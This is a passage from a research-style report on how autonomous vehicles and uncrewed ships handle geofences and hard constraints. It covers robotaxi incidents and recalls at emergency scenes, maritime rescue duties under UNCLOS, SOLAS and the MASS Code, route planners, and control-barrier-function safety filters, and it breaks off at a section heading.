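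Zoox's recall of 105 cars was a software update. As an interim measure, the company strengthened its procedures for keeping cars away from active fires, and it released the new software on 15 July. Zoox's safety committee had decided on the recall on 7 July, after discussions with NHTSA that began in June. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*, which places the fire in Las Vegas, presents the recall as following a warning letter from NHTSA to the industry, but that letter is dated 8 July, the day after the committee's decision.

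### San Francisco on the Fourth of July

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. When they tried to go home, Waymos blocked intersections and left some people stuck behind them for over three hours, according to a New York Times report cited in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026). KQED (2026) counted more than 30 Waymos stuck in the show's only parking area, which they blocked for hours. Over a dozen Waymos seemed to have broken down, and tow trucks removed several whose batteries had run out (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis disabled and towed during San Francisco's July 4 gridlock*).

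Human drivers were stuck in the same jam, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. Some drivers told reporters they sat in standing traffic past 1:30 a.m., according to KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4*. The robotaxis did make the jam harder to clear, because a driverless car with a dead battery needs a tow truck, which also has to get through the traffic.

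A geofence could have helped only before the cars became trapped. California's emergency geofencing law had taken effect three days earlier, but nobody used it that night, according to the Live in the Future blog post *California Just Gave First Responders a 2-Minute Kill Switch for Robotaxis* (2026).

At least two Waymos also failed to recognise fireworks as a hazard and drove over them, and one caught fire. The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, complained to the state about that night and about a power cut in December 2025, writing that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough". Fortune (2025) reported that Waymos had stopped at dead traffic lights and blocked streets during the power cut.

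### When the cars crossed lines they should have respected

Waymos sometimes failed to stop at boundaries on freeways. They drove past closure signs into construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Waymo gave two reasons in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its filing for a June recall. Sometimes the software did not recognise the construction zone. In other cases it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which suggests that it treated the boundary as a soft constraint and crossed it to avoid something it ranked as worse. The rule-ranking planner described earlier, which crossed a solid line to avoid a collision, works on the same principle. In the construction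 zones, the ranking produced an unjustified exception, and the car drove at speed towards road workers.

The problem persisted, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or injury. Around the same time, a Waymo met a rolling roadblock, in which a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to overtake on the shoulder until the police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting such a roadblock as a newcomer to California and staying behind the police car despite being puzzled.

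California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars and is keeping them off freeways nationwide until it has a better remedy. The cars had failed to comply with small closures, and the interim remedy is a very large keep-out zone. Hogan raises the possibility that police might direct a robotaxi onto a highway it is not allowed to use. If the diversion was necessary and the car did not comply, the fixed geographic limit would have caused a missed exception.

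Two other recalls suggest that making cars less hesitant has its own dangers. In December 2025 Waymo recalled software that let cars stop for a school bus and then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company mentions that it had designed features to avoid impeding buses. If those features contributed, a measure against blocking the road led cars to pass children getting on and off. (A remote assistant's mistake explains at least one of the later violations.)

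The other recall, in November 2026, concerned officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The cars in Austin, by contrast, had ignored hand signals.

### Sorting the incidents by cause

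The table sorts the incidents by whether a rule, the map or the car's perception was at fault.

| Incident | How it ended | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, fire scene, October 2025 | Car stuck on a hose | Perception |
| Austin, Nueces Street, 1 March 2026 | Officer drove the car away within two minutes of arriving | A rule to yield by stopping |
| Austin, Sixth and Guadalupe, 1 March 2026 | Cars left after several minutes and a call to remote assistance | Perception of hand signals; keep-out zone late and too small |
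| Phoenix and Bay Area construction zones, April and May 2026 | Cars drove into the closed areas | Perception; wrong ranking of rules |
| Dallas, gas explosion, 2026 | Deputy constable drove the car away | Unclear |
| Las Vegas, fire scene, 20 June 2026 | Car reversed under remote guidance | Perception |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Hours of gridlock; tow trucks removed several cars | Traffic and empty batteries; perception of fireworks |
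| California, rolling roadblock, autumn 2026 | Police blocked the car | Perception |

Perception problems caused most of the incidents in the table. If Waymo's account is correct, the Nueces Street incident was caused by a rule about yielding, not a geographic limit, and better sensors would not have prevented it. A faulty map contributed to the incident at Sixth and Guadalupe, where the cars lacked a keep-out zone that the city expected them to have.

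None of these cars is known to have obeyed a geographic limit when the emergency required crossing it. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because bystanders are unlikely to film a robotaxi taking a longer route to stay inside its service area, and only the company's logs would show the delay.

### The study of stopping failures

Tandon and colleagues collected 11 publicly documented incidents from 2022 to 2026 and labelled each with the part or parts of the system that failed: perception, which detects and identifies objects; planning, which chooses a path; or control, which carries it out. Seven incidents have two labels. Control appears seven times, planning six and perception five, so no single stage dominates.

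The sample is too small and uneven to show how common each failure is, and the researchers acknowledge that it is not comprehensive. Five of the 11 entries come from one 2024 hearing in the California State Assembly. Another entry is about a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine in Hollywood, and the entry for San Francisco's transport agency covers repeated stops in traffic lanes rather than a single event.

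The labels also leave some causes uncertain. The study attributes the Nueces Street blockage to perception and planning, although Waymo says the car saw the ambulance. In another entry, a human driver hit a pedestrian, who then ended up under an automated car. The study's discussion gives the car's sudden stop as the cause, but its table records that the car dragged the pedestrian, and a stop alone would not do that. The two explanations call for different fixes, because the first implies that the car should have kept moving and the second that it should have stayed still.

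None of the 11 descriptions involves a geofence. In the closest case, several cars pulled over during a storm in Austin and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A limit on weather conditions, not location, triggered those stops.

The main proposal is to make cars respond to people's gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide, under controlled conditions and with a standard set of gestures. Smoke, bad weather or a fire engine parked in the way could make it much less reliable. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the software to estimate the probability that it has understood the gesture and pass that to the planner. They want it to do the same for the probability that the person has the authority to make the gesture, so that not just anyone can wave a robotaxi through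 a red light.

They also recommend official data on roadworks, which the US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange publishes in a form that cars can read, but only where local authorities supply it. Cars might also follow spoken commands such as "pull over at the curb", but researchers have mostly tested this in simulated or constrained settings. These proposals suit the second Austin blockage well, because several people there were trying to direct the cars. They would have helped less on Nueces Street, unless someone had immediately waved the car through its turn.

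### Passengers who want to leave

Passengers can also have an emergency. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in one of the Waymos that entered the Bay Area construction zone in May. He told a television station that the car accelerated to about 70 miles per hour in the closed lane and that they felt helpless: "You can't jump into the seat. No one was picking up." Rose Peterson was in a Waymo that drove over an exploding firework on 4 July. She said the car smelled as if it was on fire and then stalled at the next intersection.

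Both incidents show how little a passenger can do, even in a Waymo, which has a steering wheel that a police officer may use. Neither passenger needed the car to cross a forbidden line, though Slade did need it to get back behind one.

None of the incidents above involved a passenger fleeing an attacker, but such a case would test the limits more directly. Suppose one man stands in front of a robotaxi while another tries to open its door. The car stops because it must not hit a pedestrian. A human driver might reverse, cross a solid line or mount an empty pavement, but a car with hard constraints against all three would stay where it was. A button that let passengers relax the constraints would help in this case, but a drunk passenger could also use it to avoid waiting at a junction.

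A robotaxi can take a passenger only as far as the edge of its service area, even if the nearest hospital or police station is just outside it. That may be tolerable for someone who can walk the last 200 metres, but a passenger with a serious injury would need either an exception to the limit or an ambulance.

### What the companies' safety figures leave out

Waymo's main defence is that, by its own account, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Other figures also suggest that self-driving cars crash less, though less precisely. Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 vehicle crashes in 2024. The city recorded two that involved a self-driving car, while federal figures show fewer than two dozen. These totals alone can't be used to compare crash rates, because robotaxis drove only a small share of the county's miles.

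Even a perfect crash record would not answer the complaint that robotaxis get in the way at emergencies, because crash statistics leave out cars that block an ambulance without touching it. A fair comparison would weigh the injuries robotaxis prevent against the harm from the delays they cause, but nobody has good figures for that harm. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents by April 2026, from collisions to stalled cars, though nobody has independently verified the submitted reports. Live in the Future points out that there is no standard count of human drivers who block ambulances either, so it is unclear whether robotaxis are worse.

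If the 95% figure is right, the prevented crashes could easily outweigh a few minutes' delay at a handful of emergency scenes. That would be a good reason to keep robotaxis on the road, but the delays would still be worth fixing, because a car can both avoid collisions and clear a street when an officer asks.

Waymo sent no one to the council committees' joint meeting on 29 April. It told The Austin Chronicle that it had already answered the city's questions and given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" that included lessons learned and planned improvements. Because the overview is confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the company changed how its cars yield in the middle of a turn.

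### What regulators did

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless systems that the agency had identified "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with police and other emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). The cars had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency." He promised to schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear the companies' solutions.

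The letter was not binding. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the letter named no company and set no performance standard, although it threatened enforcement against developers who did not act. NHTSA had not opened an investigation, and it was unclear what penalty a company might face, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. Waymo declined to comment.

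After the letter, NHTSA kept working on general standards. In *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency announced that it had begun developing new safety guidance and competency standards for automated cars. It hopes to finish the standards before President Trump's current term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced an AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. By November, NHTSA was also examining whether Waymo's school-bus remedy had failed, since most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the update.

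A 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could log incidents and ask for faster geofencing but not require it. Under a law passed in 2025, companies have needed the state's authorisation to carry passengers since the end of May 2026. They must certify that their cars can obey traffic law and submit a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with the cars. The state can suspend or revoke the authorisation. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the new rules to cars that had blocked first responders.

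The plan is useful, but it mainly tells crews what to do about the car. Austin's crews already had such training on 1 March. The training probably helped the officer move the first car quickly, but the cars at Sixth and Guadalupe still stood there for several minutes.

In October 2026, *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, 2026) reported a new rule that fines a company when its car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. Both Austin blockages were much shorter than that. The rule would punish a company that abandoned a dead car in front of a fire station, but it gives little incentive to shorten a five-minute delay to one minute, and those four minutes may be critical for an ambulance crew. California's freeway ban in November had a more immediate effect, because it removed the cars from the places where they kept failing.

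## What must an uncrewed ship do when rescue or collision avoidance leads into a forbidden area?

A ship has a legal duty to go to people in danger, whereas regulators want robotaxis to stay out of the way at emergencies. If those people are in a prohibited area, the law that closes it may make an exception for rescue, as British law does for the safety zones around oil and gas platforms, but the ship still can't enter if the water is too shallow. For uncrewed ships, a new international code leaves the decision to a human master, who may be on shore. Recent planning software can avoid shallow water or react to visible hazards, but it has no record of which closed areas a ship may legally enter for a rescue.

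### The duty to assist

The central text is Article 98 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). States must require the masters of their ships to assist "any person found at sea in danger of being lost" and, when they learn of people in distress, to go to them as fast as possible, as far as can reasonably be expected. Both duties apply only if the master can act "without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers". *Legal Framework* (2025), a summary of the law by Britain's Cranston Inquiry, finds similar duties in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) and a 1979 convention on search and rescue.

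SOLAS places the duty to rescue on the master. Under Chapter V, regulation 33, as Lloyd's List quotes it, a master who receives "information from any source" that people are in distress is "bound to proceed with all speed to their assistance". Lloyd's List, writing about ships that meet migrant boats, adds that a master may refuse only in special circumstances, and that purely commercial reasons would probably not count. Neither SOLAS nor UNCLOS specifies a penalty, so any punishment must come from national law.

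According to Halog's *(No) Help in Sight?*, the duty to rescue covers anyone in danger of being lost, meaning that an experienced sailor would have reasonable grounds to fear for their life. A ship several days away need not turn back when others are much closer, but it might have to if it is the only one available. Rescue also overrides private obligations. In 1880 an English court held in *Scaramanga v. Stamp* that nobody should be worse off for helping others at sea, for example if it makes them late in fulfilling a contract.

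The duty applies to all vessels and in all areas of the sea, as Heidar says in a presentation. But Article 98 does not mention prohibited zones. If the state that controls a zone has made no exception for rescue, one state's law may require a master to enter the zone while another's forbids it.

The dangers that excuse a master also fit an uncrewed ship poorly. Without crew or passengers, only danger to the ship itself remains on the list, so the master has fewer excuses for staying away. The list also omits danger to people outside the ship, such as divers in a closed area or workers on a platform. A master who stayed away to protect them would have to argue that nobody could reasonably expect the ship to enter.

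### Does an empty ship have to rescue anyone?

Some legal scholars would lower the standard for rescue by uncrewed ships, because nobody on board can pull a person out of the water or care for them afterwards. Halog disagrees, arguing that if a state must require its ships to rescue people, it must also require the preparations that make rescue possible. Otherwise an owner could escape the duty by building a ship that cannot help.

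Halog suggests equipment that lets people climb aboard unaided, and an emergency room with food, water and basic medical supplies. The ship could then carry the survivors to shore. Halog concedes that an uncrewed ship cannot provide trained medical care and that the equipment would add to the cost, but considers this a matter of money, not feasibility. The argument for preparation is convincing, but Halog leaves open how much equipment is enough and gives no cost figures.

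It was also unclear who owes the duty. Coito (2021), a US Coast Guard officer, points out in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that the treaties assign it to the master, whom international law defines as the person in command of the ship. Coito found no agreement on who that person is when nobody is on board, and it could be the operator on shore or even the programmer. If an uncrewed ship had no master at all, it was unclear whether the duty would still exist.

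### Departing from the collision rules

Ships avoid each other by following the international collision regulations (COLREGs). Rule 2(b), reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, contains a general exception. Mariners must consider all dangers and any special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels, "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Austin writes in *General Prudential Rule (ColRegs/ Inland 2(b)* that the rule has hardly changed since 1864.

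Under Rule 2(a), owners, masters and crews are responsible if they neglect a precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances require. An owner might therefore still be liable if its planner followed every other rule but hit another ship it could have avoided.

The exception makes ships' movements harder to predict, because prediction is only possible if ships usually follow the same rules. Bozzi (2024), in *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, discusses a narrower exception in Rule 17 for the "stand-on" vessel, which should normally hold its course and speed while the other gives way. It may depart from its obligations only if this is a necessary and proportionate response to an immediate risk of collision. Bozzi notes that such exceptions make it harder to write rigorous rules with predictable results.

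Rule 2(b) permits a departure only from "these Rules", meaning the collision regulations. This matters for geofences because the rule does not by itself permit a ship to enter an area that a different law has closed.

### Safety zones around oil and gas platforms

Legislators can write exceptions into a forbidden zone, as Britain's *Petroleum Act 1987* does for offshore installations. The Act forbids vessels to enter or remain in the safety zone, which extends 500 metres around an installation, except under an order or regulations, or with the consent of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. HSE says that even a small fishing vessel can do considerable damage if it hits an installation, and that a skipper who is unsure whether a zone exists should assume that it does.

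*The Offshore Installations (Safety Zones) Regulations 1987* list six cases in which a vessel may enter a safety zone. Three cover routine work on cables and pipelines, on the installation itself, and by lighthouse authorities. The other three cover emergencies, when a vessel may enter "in connection with the saving or attempted saving of life or property", because of "stress of weather", or "when in distress". i-law describes the same three emergency exceptions in an earlier Act, which was the main legislation on the subject until 1971.

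A vessel may enter a British safety zone if its entry is connected with saving life or property. This exception is broader than Rule 2(b), which allows a departure only if it is necessary, and the American rule for drone pilots, who may break a rule only "to the extent necessary". It matters most when the person in danger is inside the zone, because a ship that obeyed the limit could never reach them. If the person is on the far side of the platform, going around a circular zone with a radius of 500 metres instead of straight through adds at most 571 metres, which takes 57 seconds at 10 metres per second.

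None of the six exceptions explicitly covers avoiding a collision. A human master who swerved into a safety zone to miss another vessel could argue afterwards that the ship was saving life or property, or perhaps that it was in distress. But the programmer of an uncrewed ship has to decide beforehand whether an imminent collision counts, and a ship whose software covered only the obvious rescue cases might not swerve.

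The exceptions also don't require a vessel to ask the installation's manager before entering. HSE advises fishing vessel masters who need to retrieve equipment from a zone to contact the manager first. Doing the same before a rescue would make sense if there is time, because the manager may know about divers or a gas leak that the ship cannot detect.

### Why shallow water is different

The law creates safety zones, so it can also allow ships to enter them. But a ship that draws 8 metres will run aground in 5 metres of water whatever the law permits, and it may then block the channel, spill fuel or need rescuing itself.

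Shallow water can even justify an exception to the collision rules. Knowledge of Sea's *COLREG Rule No 02*, a page for trainee officers, gives the example of a ship that should turn to give way but cannot because the water on that side is too shallow. Rule 2(b) allows the ship to depart from the rule that requires the turn. A planner should therefore give depth precedence over the normal collision rules, but it may have to allow entry into a legally forbidden zone for a rescue.

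The duty to assist still applies when a ship cannot reach someone. Halog reads the duty to "render assistance" more broadly than the duty to proceed to the rescue, to include any contribution to saving the person. A cargo ship too deep to cross a sandbank could wait at its edge, report the position, light up the water and shelter a smaller rescue boat from the waves. An uncrewed ship could do most of this too, if its software did not resume the voyage when the ship could not reach the person.

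The area too shallow for a ship also changes with the tide and the ship's speed. A ship sits lower the faster it moves through shallow water, an effect called squat, so slowing down may let it pass where it would otherwise touch the bottom. A depth limit should be a hard constraint, but its position should depend on the actual depth and the ship's load and speed. A line drawn for the lowest tide could keep a ship away from a swimmer it could safely reach at high water.

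### The MASS Code

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first code for uncrewed and partly automated ships, the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026). The code applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if they have a crew. It excludes warships and government ships on non-commercial service, so it would not cover a state-run patrol boat like the one in the divers' area example.

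The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, and its provisions mostly use the word "should". IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for a binding version:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | IMO re-establishes a working group to plan an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work on the mandatory code begins |
| By 1 July 2030 | IMO expects to adopt it |
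| 1 January 2032 | It enters into force |

The last date could change, because IMO's road map includes an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough.

#### The operational envelope and fallback states

Under the Code, each ship should have an operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits. This includes the geographic area where the ship operates, the weather and traffic it can handle, and the radio coverage it needs. Each automated system on the ship also has an operational design domain, which may have geographic boundaries. The system should be able to detect whether it is still within them. If one system leaves its domain but the whole ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is only in a "degraded state".

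A ship that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined in advance and operators can test. This state serves the same purpose as an automated car's minimal risk condition, but the ship does not necessarily stop. While it returns to its envelope, it should avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. If the situation exceeds what the fallback state can handle, contingency plans apply.

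These provisions can conflict with the duty to assist. Suppose the envelope of a coastal cargo ship ends at a line on the chart, and someone is in the water 2 kilometres beyond it. If the ship crosses the line, it should enter a fallback state that brings it back inside the envelope. The Code has no explicit exception for rescue. The master could override the navigation system and steer the ship remotely, but the envelope covers remote operation too, so the ship would still be outside it.

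Designers can prevent this conflict by including rescue among the uses in the envelope, with a larger permitted area and perhaps a lower speed. Otherwise, the owner has a reason to keep the ship inside its usual area. CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, warns that owners and operators who exceed documented operating limits could become legally liable. It also mentions an IMO decision that state-funded rescue services do not have to recover uncrewed vessels, so an owner might have to pay to retrieve a ship that broke down outside the permitted area.

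#### The master decides

The Code resolves Coito's question by requiring every ship to have a human master in every mode of operation, who may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several people may serve as master during one voyage, but only one at a time. The master should have the means to intervene, and the override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.

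The Code treats collision avoidance and rescue differently. An autonomous navigation system should be able to act in time to avoid ships, fixed objects and the seabed without creating another intolerable risk to the ship, other vessels or the environment. It should also stay within set limits of the planned route. If it must depart from the voyage plan, it should alert the master, and it should not be able to use a changed plan without the master's approval. The system can therefore make a short swerve automatically, but a human would normally have to decide whether to divert several kilometres to a person in the water.

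Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the Code. It defines autonomous systems as able to act without human intervention but also requires human oversight, so it is doubtful whether any function can be completely autonomous. Friedman was working from a draft, but the adopted text keeps both provisions. They are easier to reconcile for a brief manoeuvre than for a whole voyage, because a system may act alone "under specified conditions" while a person remains responsible for the ship. In practice, that person may not be able to understand the situation quickly enough.

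#### Search and rescue

IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress, according to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025). Under a short chapter of the adopted Code, the master should comply with the SOLAS duties, and the ship and its operations centre should have a rescue plan specific to that ship. People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew. The ship should accommodate survivors until they reach a place of safety and give them a way to talk to the operations centre.

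This largely supports Halog, who argued, based on an earlier draft of the Code, that just passing on a distress signal would not be enough. But the Code sets goals and leaves the details to each ship's flag state, so one state might accept a ladder and a heated cabin, while another might require a system that lifts an unconscious person out of the water.

The chapter is also hard to reconcile with the manning provisions, which say the master should be physically on board if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would apply as soon as an uncrewed ship picked up its first survivor, when its master might be hundreds of kilometres away. The arrangements for talking to the operations centre suggest that IMO did not intend this. The mandatory version could add an exception for rescued people.

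The Code does not cover entry into zones that coastal states have closed. A master ashore therefore has to know the exceptions for each zone, and the navigation system has to be able to carry out the master's decision. A system that rejected every route through a safety zone would block a lawful rescue that the master had approved, unless the master could override it.

### A planner that covers shoals with circles

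*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that accounts for other ships and shallow water in one calculation. The researchers work at Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships.

The planner chooses a velocity, which combines speed and direction. For each nearby ship that might come too close, it calculates all the velocities that would lead to a collision if neither vessel then changed course or speed. On a graph of possible velocities, these form a cone. The planner draws a line along one edge of the cone and allows only the velocities on the side of the line away from the cone. The collision regulations determine which edge it uses, so if the ship has to turn to starboard, the line rules out passing on the other side.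 The planner widens the cone to allow for errors in the other ship's measured position and speed.

Among the velocities that remain, the planner picks the one closest to what the ship would do if nothing were in the way:

minimise ‖*v* − *v*<sub>ref</sub>‖ subject to *Av* ≤ *b*

Here *v* is the chosen velocity and *v*<sub>ref</sub> the preferred one. Each row of *Av* ≤ *b* is a hard constraint, a straight-line limit set by another ship or by the uncrewed ship's own maximum speed.

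This method does not suit the irregular shapes of shoals, so the planner covers them with circles and treats each circle as a stationary obstacle. In the paper's two examples, a program chose from 1,681 possible centres and 12 radii between 100 and 1,200 metres. It had to cover every sampled point of shallow water, with a penalty for each extra circle and each point of deep water covered. It used four circles for each shoal and took less than three seconds. The circles covered about 33% and 30% more area than the shoals. A finer grid of possible centres reduced the excess to 23% and 25%, and Patil and colleagues expect it to be smaller for larger shoals.

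On an ordinary voyage, avoiding the extra area makes little difference. In a rescue, a person might be floating in water that is deep enough for the ship but inside one of the circles. The planner would keep the ship away because it simplifies the chart, although neither the law nor the depth requires it. The ship could avoid this by switching to a more detailed depth model near the person.

Patil and colleagues tested the planner in two simulated encounters, each with a destination 7,000 metres away in a straight line and a cruising speed of 10 metres per second.

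| Encounter | Shoals | Circles | Distance sailed | Closest approach to another ship | Slowest calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ship head-on | 1 | 3 | 7,840 m | 552 m | 4.83 ms |
| One ship head-on, one crossing | 3 | 8 | 7,818 m | 597 m | 5.79 ms |

The ship avoided the shoals and complied with the collision regulations in both runs, with a detour of about 12%. The calculations were easily fast enough, since the planner needed a new velocity only every 100 milliseconds. But two simulations with plenty of room are weak evidence of how the planner would perform in a crowded harbour, and neither included a person in the water or a legally closed area.

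If no velocity meets every constraint, the planner stops the ship. Stopping is sensible near a shoal but may not be safe in traffic. A stationary ship cannot run onto a shoal or exceed its speed limit, so if even zero velocity breaks a constraint, that constraint must come from another vessel, and the ship may be stopping in that vessel's path.

If a 500-metre safety zone were added to this planner as another circle, the planner would treat it like a physical obstacle and ignore the exceptions in the British regulations. A better design would store legal zones separately from physical hazards and label each zone with its exceptions. For a rescue, the master could then remove the circle around a platform while keeping the circles over the shoals and a smaller one around the platform's structure.

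### A model that picks a manoeuvre until a person takes over

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) deals instead with hazards that matter because of what they mean. A sailor knows that a diver flag means people are under the water, but a conventional planner treats it as a small object or does not register it at all. The paper uses a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text together, to recognise such situations and choose a cautious manoeuvre to follow until a remote operator takes control.

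Christensen and colleagues cite early experiments with highly automated inland vessels in which operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds to take over, even in simple situations. A boat moving at 5 metres per second travels 100 metres in 20 seconds. Another study they cite found that operators did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

Their system, Semantic Lookout, is meant to start working when a fast monitor raises an alert about an unusual scene. It then takes these steps:

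1. Software marks the water in a camera image and generates short paths across it.
2. It discards paths that come too close to obstacles or leave the water, and draws the rest on the image with numbers.
3. The vision-language model picks one number, or tells the vessel to hold its position if it is unsure.
4. The vessel follows the chosen path, and the operator can take over at any moment with a joystick.

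The model cannot generate a new route or change the voyage plan. Christensen and colleagues chose these restrictions to comply with the draft MASS Code, and the adopted Code still requires the master's approval for changes to the plan.

The tests used 40 harbour scenes. Models that responded in under 10 seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower, more advanced ones. The system's choices matched human judgements more often than simple rules did, such as holding position, keeping course or heading for the most open water. It also kept the vessel farther from fires than those rules did. In a live harbour trial, the whole sequence worked, from the alert to the operator's takeover.

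This is promising evidence that a machine can recognise a temporary keep-out area that is on no chart. In the patrol boat example, such a system might detect the divers' flag and stay clear even if the chart were out of date. But it would miss a closed zone that was charted but had no visible marker. It also relies on a camera to find water, which cannot reliably measure depth. A working vessel would need to check the numbered paths against a depth chart and a list of legal zones before the model chose one.

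The fire test counted greater distance from the fire as a success, but a cautious manoeuvre is not always helpful. If people were trapped on a burning boat, the duty to assist might require the ship to approach, or at least to stay close enough to pick up anyone who jumped. Moving away for 20 seconds is reasonable at first, while nobody understands the situation, but if the operator does not then take over, the ship will fail to rescue anyone who needs help.

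### The record so far

There is no known public record of a geofence stopping an uncrewed vessel from carrying out a rescue. As with robotaxis, the lack of records is only weak evidence that this doesn't happen, because few ships operate without a crew, and those that do have nobody on board to notice a swimmer the software missed.

The US Coast Guard found that collision avoidance was switched off for a test during the VICAR 602 collision of August 2024, so the accident is not evidence of what such a system does when it can avoid a collision only by entering a forbidden area. It does show that anyone who runs a test like this needs another way to prevent collisions.

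The Coast Guard has since found that several operators ran uncrewed vessels in or near the approaches to major West Coast ports without first coordinating with the captains of the port, the officers responsible for safety there (*Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*, Marine Technology News, 2026). An officer who does not know a vessel is nearby cannot ask its operator to search for a missing person, or warn the operator that rescuers have just closed the area ahead.

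## What does the controller do when no path obeys every constraint?

When no path obeys every limit, a machine's behaviour depends on how its designers wrote the limits. If every limit is a hard constraint, the software has no valid command to send. If the limits carry penalties, the machine may breach one limit or breach them all slightly, depending on how the penalties are weighted. If the limits are strictly ranked, it gives up the lower-ranked ones first. Engineers have tried all three approaches, mostly in simulation. The most realistic tests so far, on a fighter jet, never included a case where obeying a geofence conflicted with avoiding a collision.

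This section uses the example of an uncrewed boat that is travelling at 8 metres per second and can slow down at 0.2 metres per second squared. By the braking formula *V*²/2*a*, it needs 160 metres to stop. An anchored barge appears out of the fog 120 metres ahead, so full braking would only halve the boat's speed before it hit the barge. A breakwater blocks the way to port. To pass the barge with a safe clearance, the boat must shift its path at least 60 metres to starboard, but a keep-out zone begins 40 metres to starboard. For simplicity, we assume that the boat can turn sharply enough to reach any of these paths.

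### How a safety filter works

A safety filter sits between the planner, or a human pilot, and the motors, and replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many filters identify unsafe commands with a control barrier function, a formula *h*(*x*) that turns the machine's state *x* (its position, speed and heading) into a number. The number is zero or more when the machine is safe and negative otherwise. For a geofence, the simplest choice is the distance to the boundary, which is 40 for a boat 40 metres inside, 0 on the line and −5 for a boat 5 metres beyond it.

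A filter that waited until *h* reached zero would act too late, so it limits how fast *h* may fall:

*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*γh*

If *γ* is 0.1 per second, a boat 40 metres from the boundary may approach it at up to 4 metres per second. The limit falls to 1 metre per second at 10 metres and to zero at the boundary. The boat can always move parallel to the boundary or away from it.

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use the same value of *γ* in simulations of aircraft. In simplified form, their filter solves this problem again and again as the aircraft moves:

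minimise ‖*u* − *u*<sub>d</sub>‖² subject to *dh*/*dt* ≥ −*γh*

Here *u*<sub>d</sub> is the command the pilot or planner requests, and *u* is the one the filter sends. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints like these is called a quadratic program, and a computer can solve a small one in well under a millisecond.

A machine that starts with *h* at zero or above is mathematically guaranteed to stay there, provided that some available command always meets the condition. A badly chosen *h* may leave no such command. Suppose the designers set *h* to the boat's distance from the barge. At 120 metres, the condition allows 12 metres per second, so the filter lets the boat continue at 8. At 80 metres, the limit has fallen to 8 metres per second, and the boat must now slow down at 0.8 metres per second squared, four times the deceleration it can manage.

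A better function subtracts the braking distance from the distance *d* to the barge:

*h* = *d* − *V*²/2*a*

When the barge appears, *h* is 120 − 160 = −40. The boat is still 15 seconds from the barge but already outside its safe set for braking.

### Why the limits contradict each other

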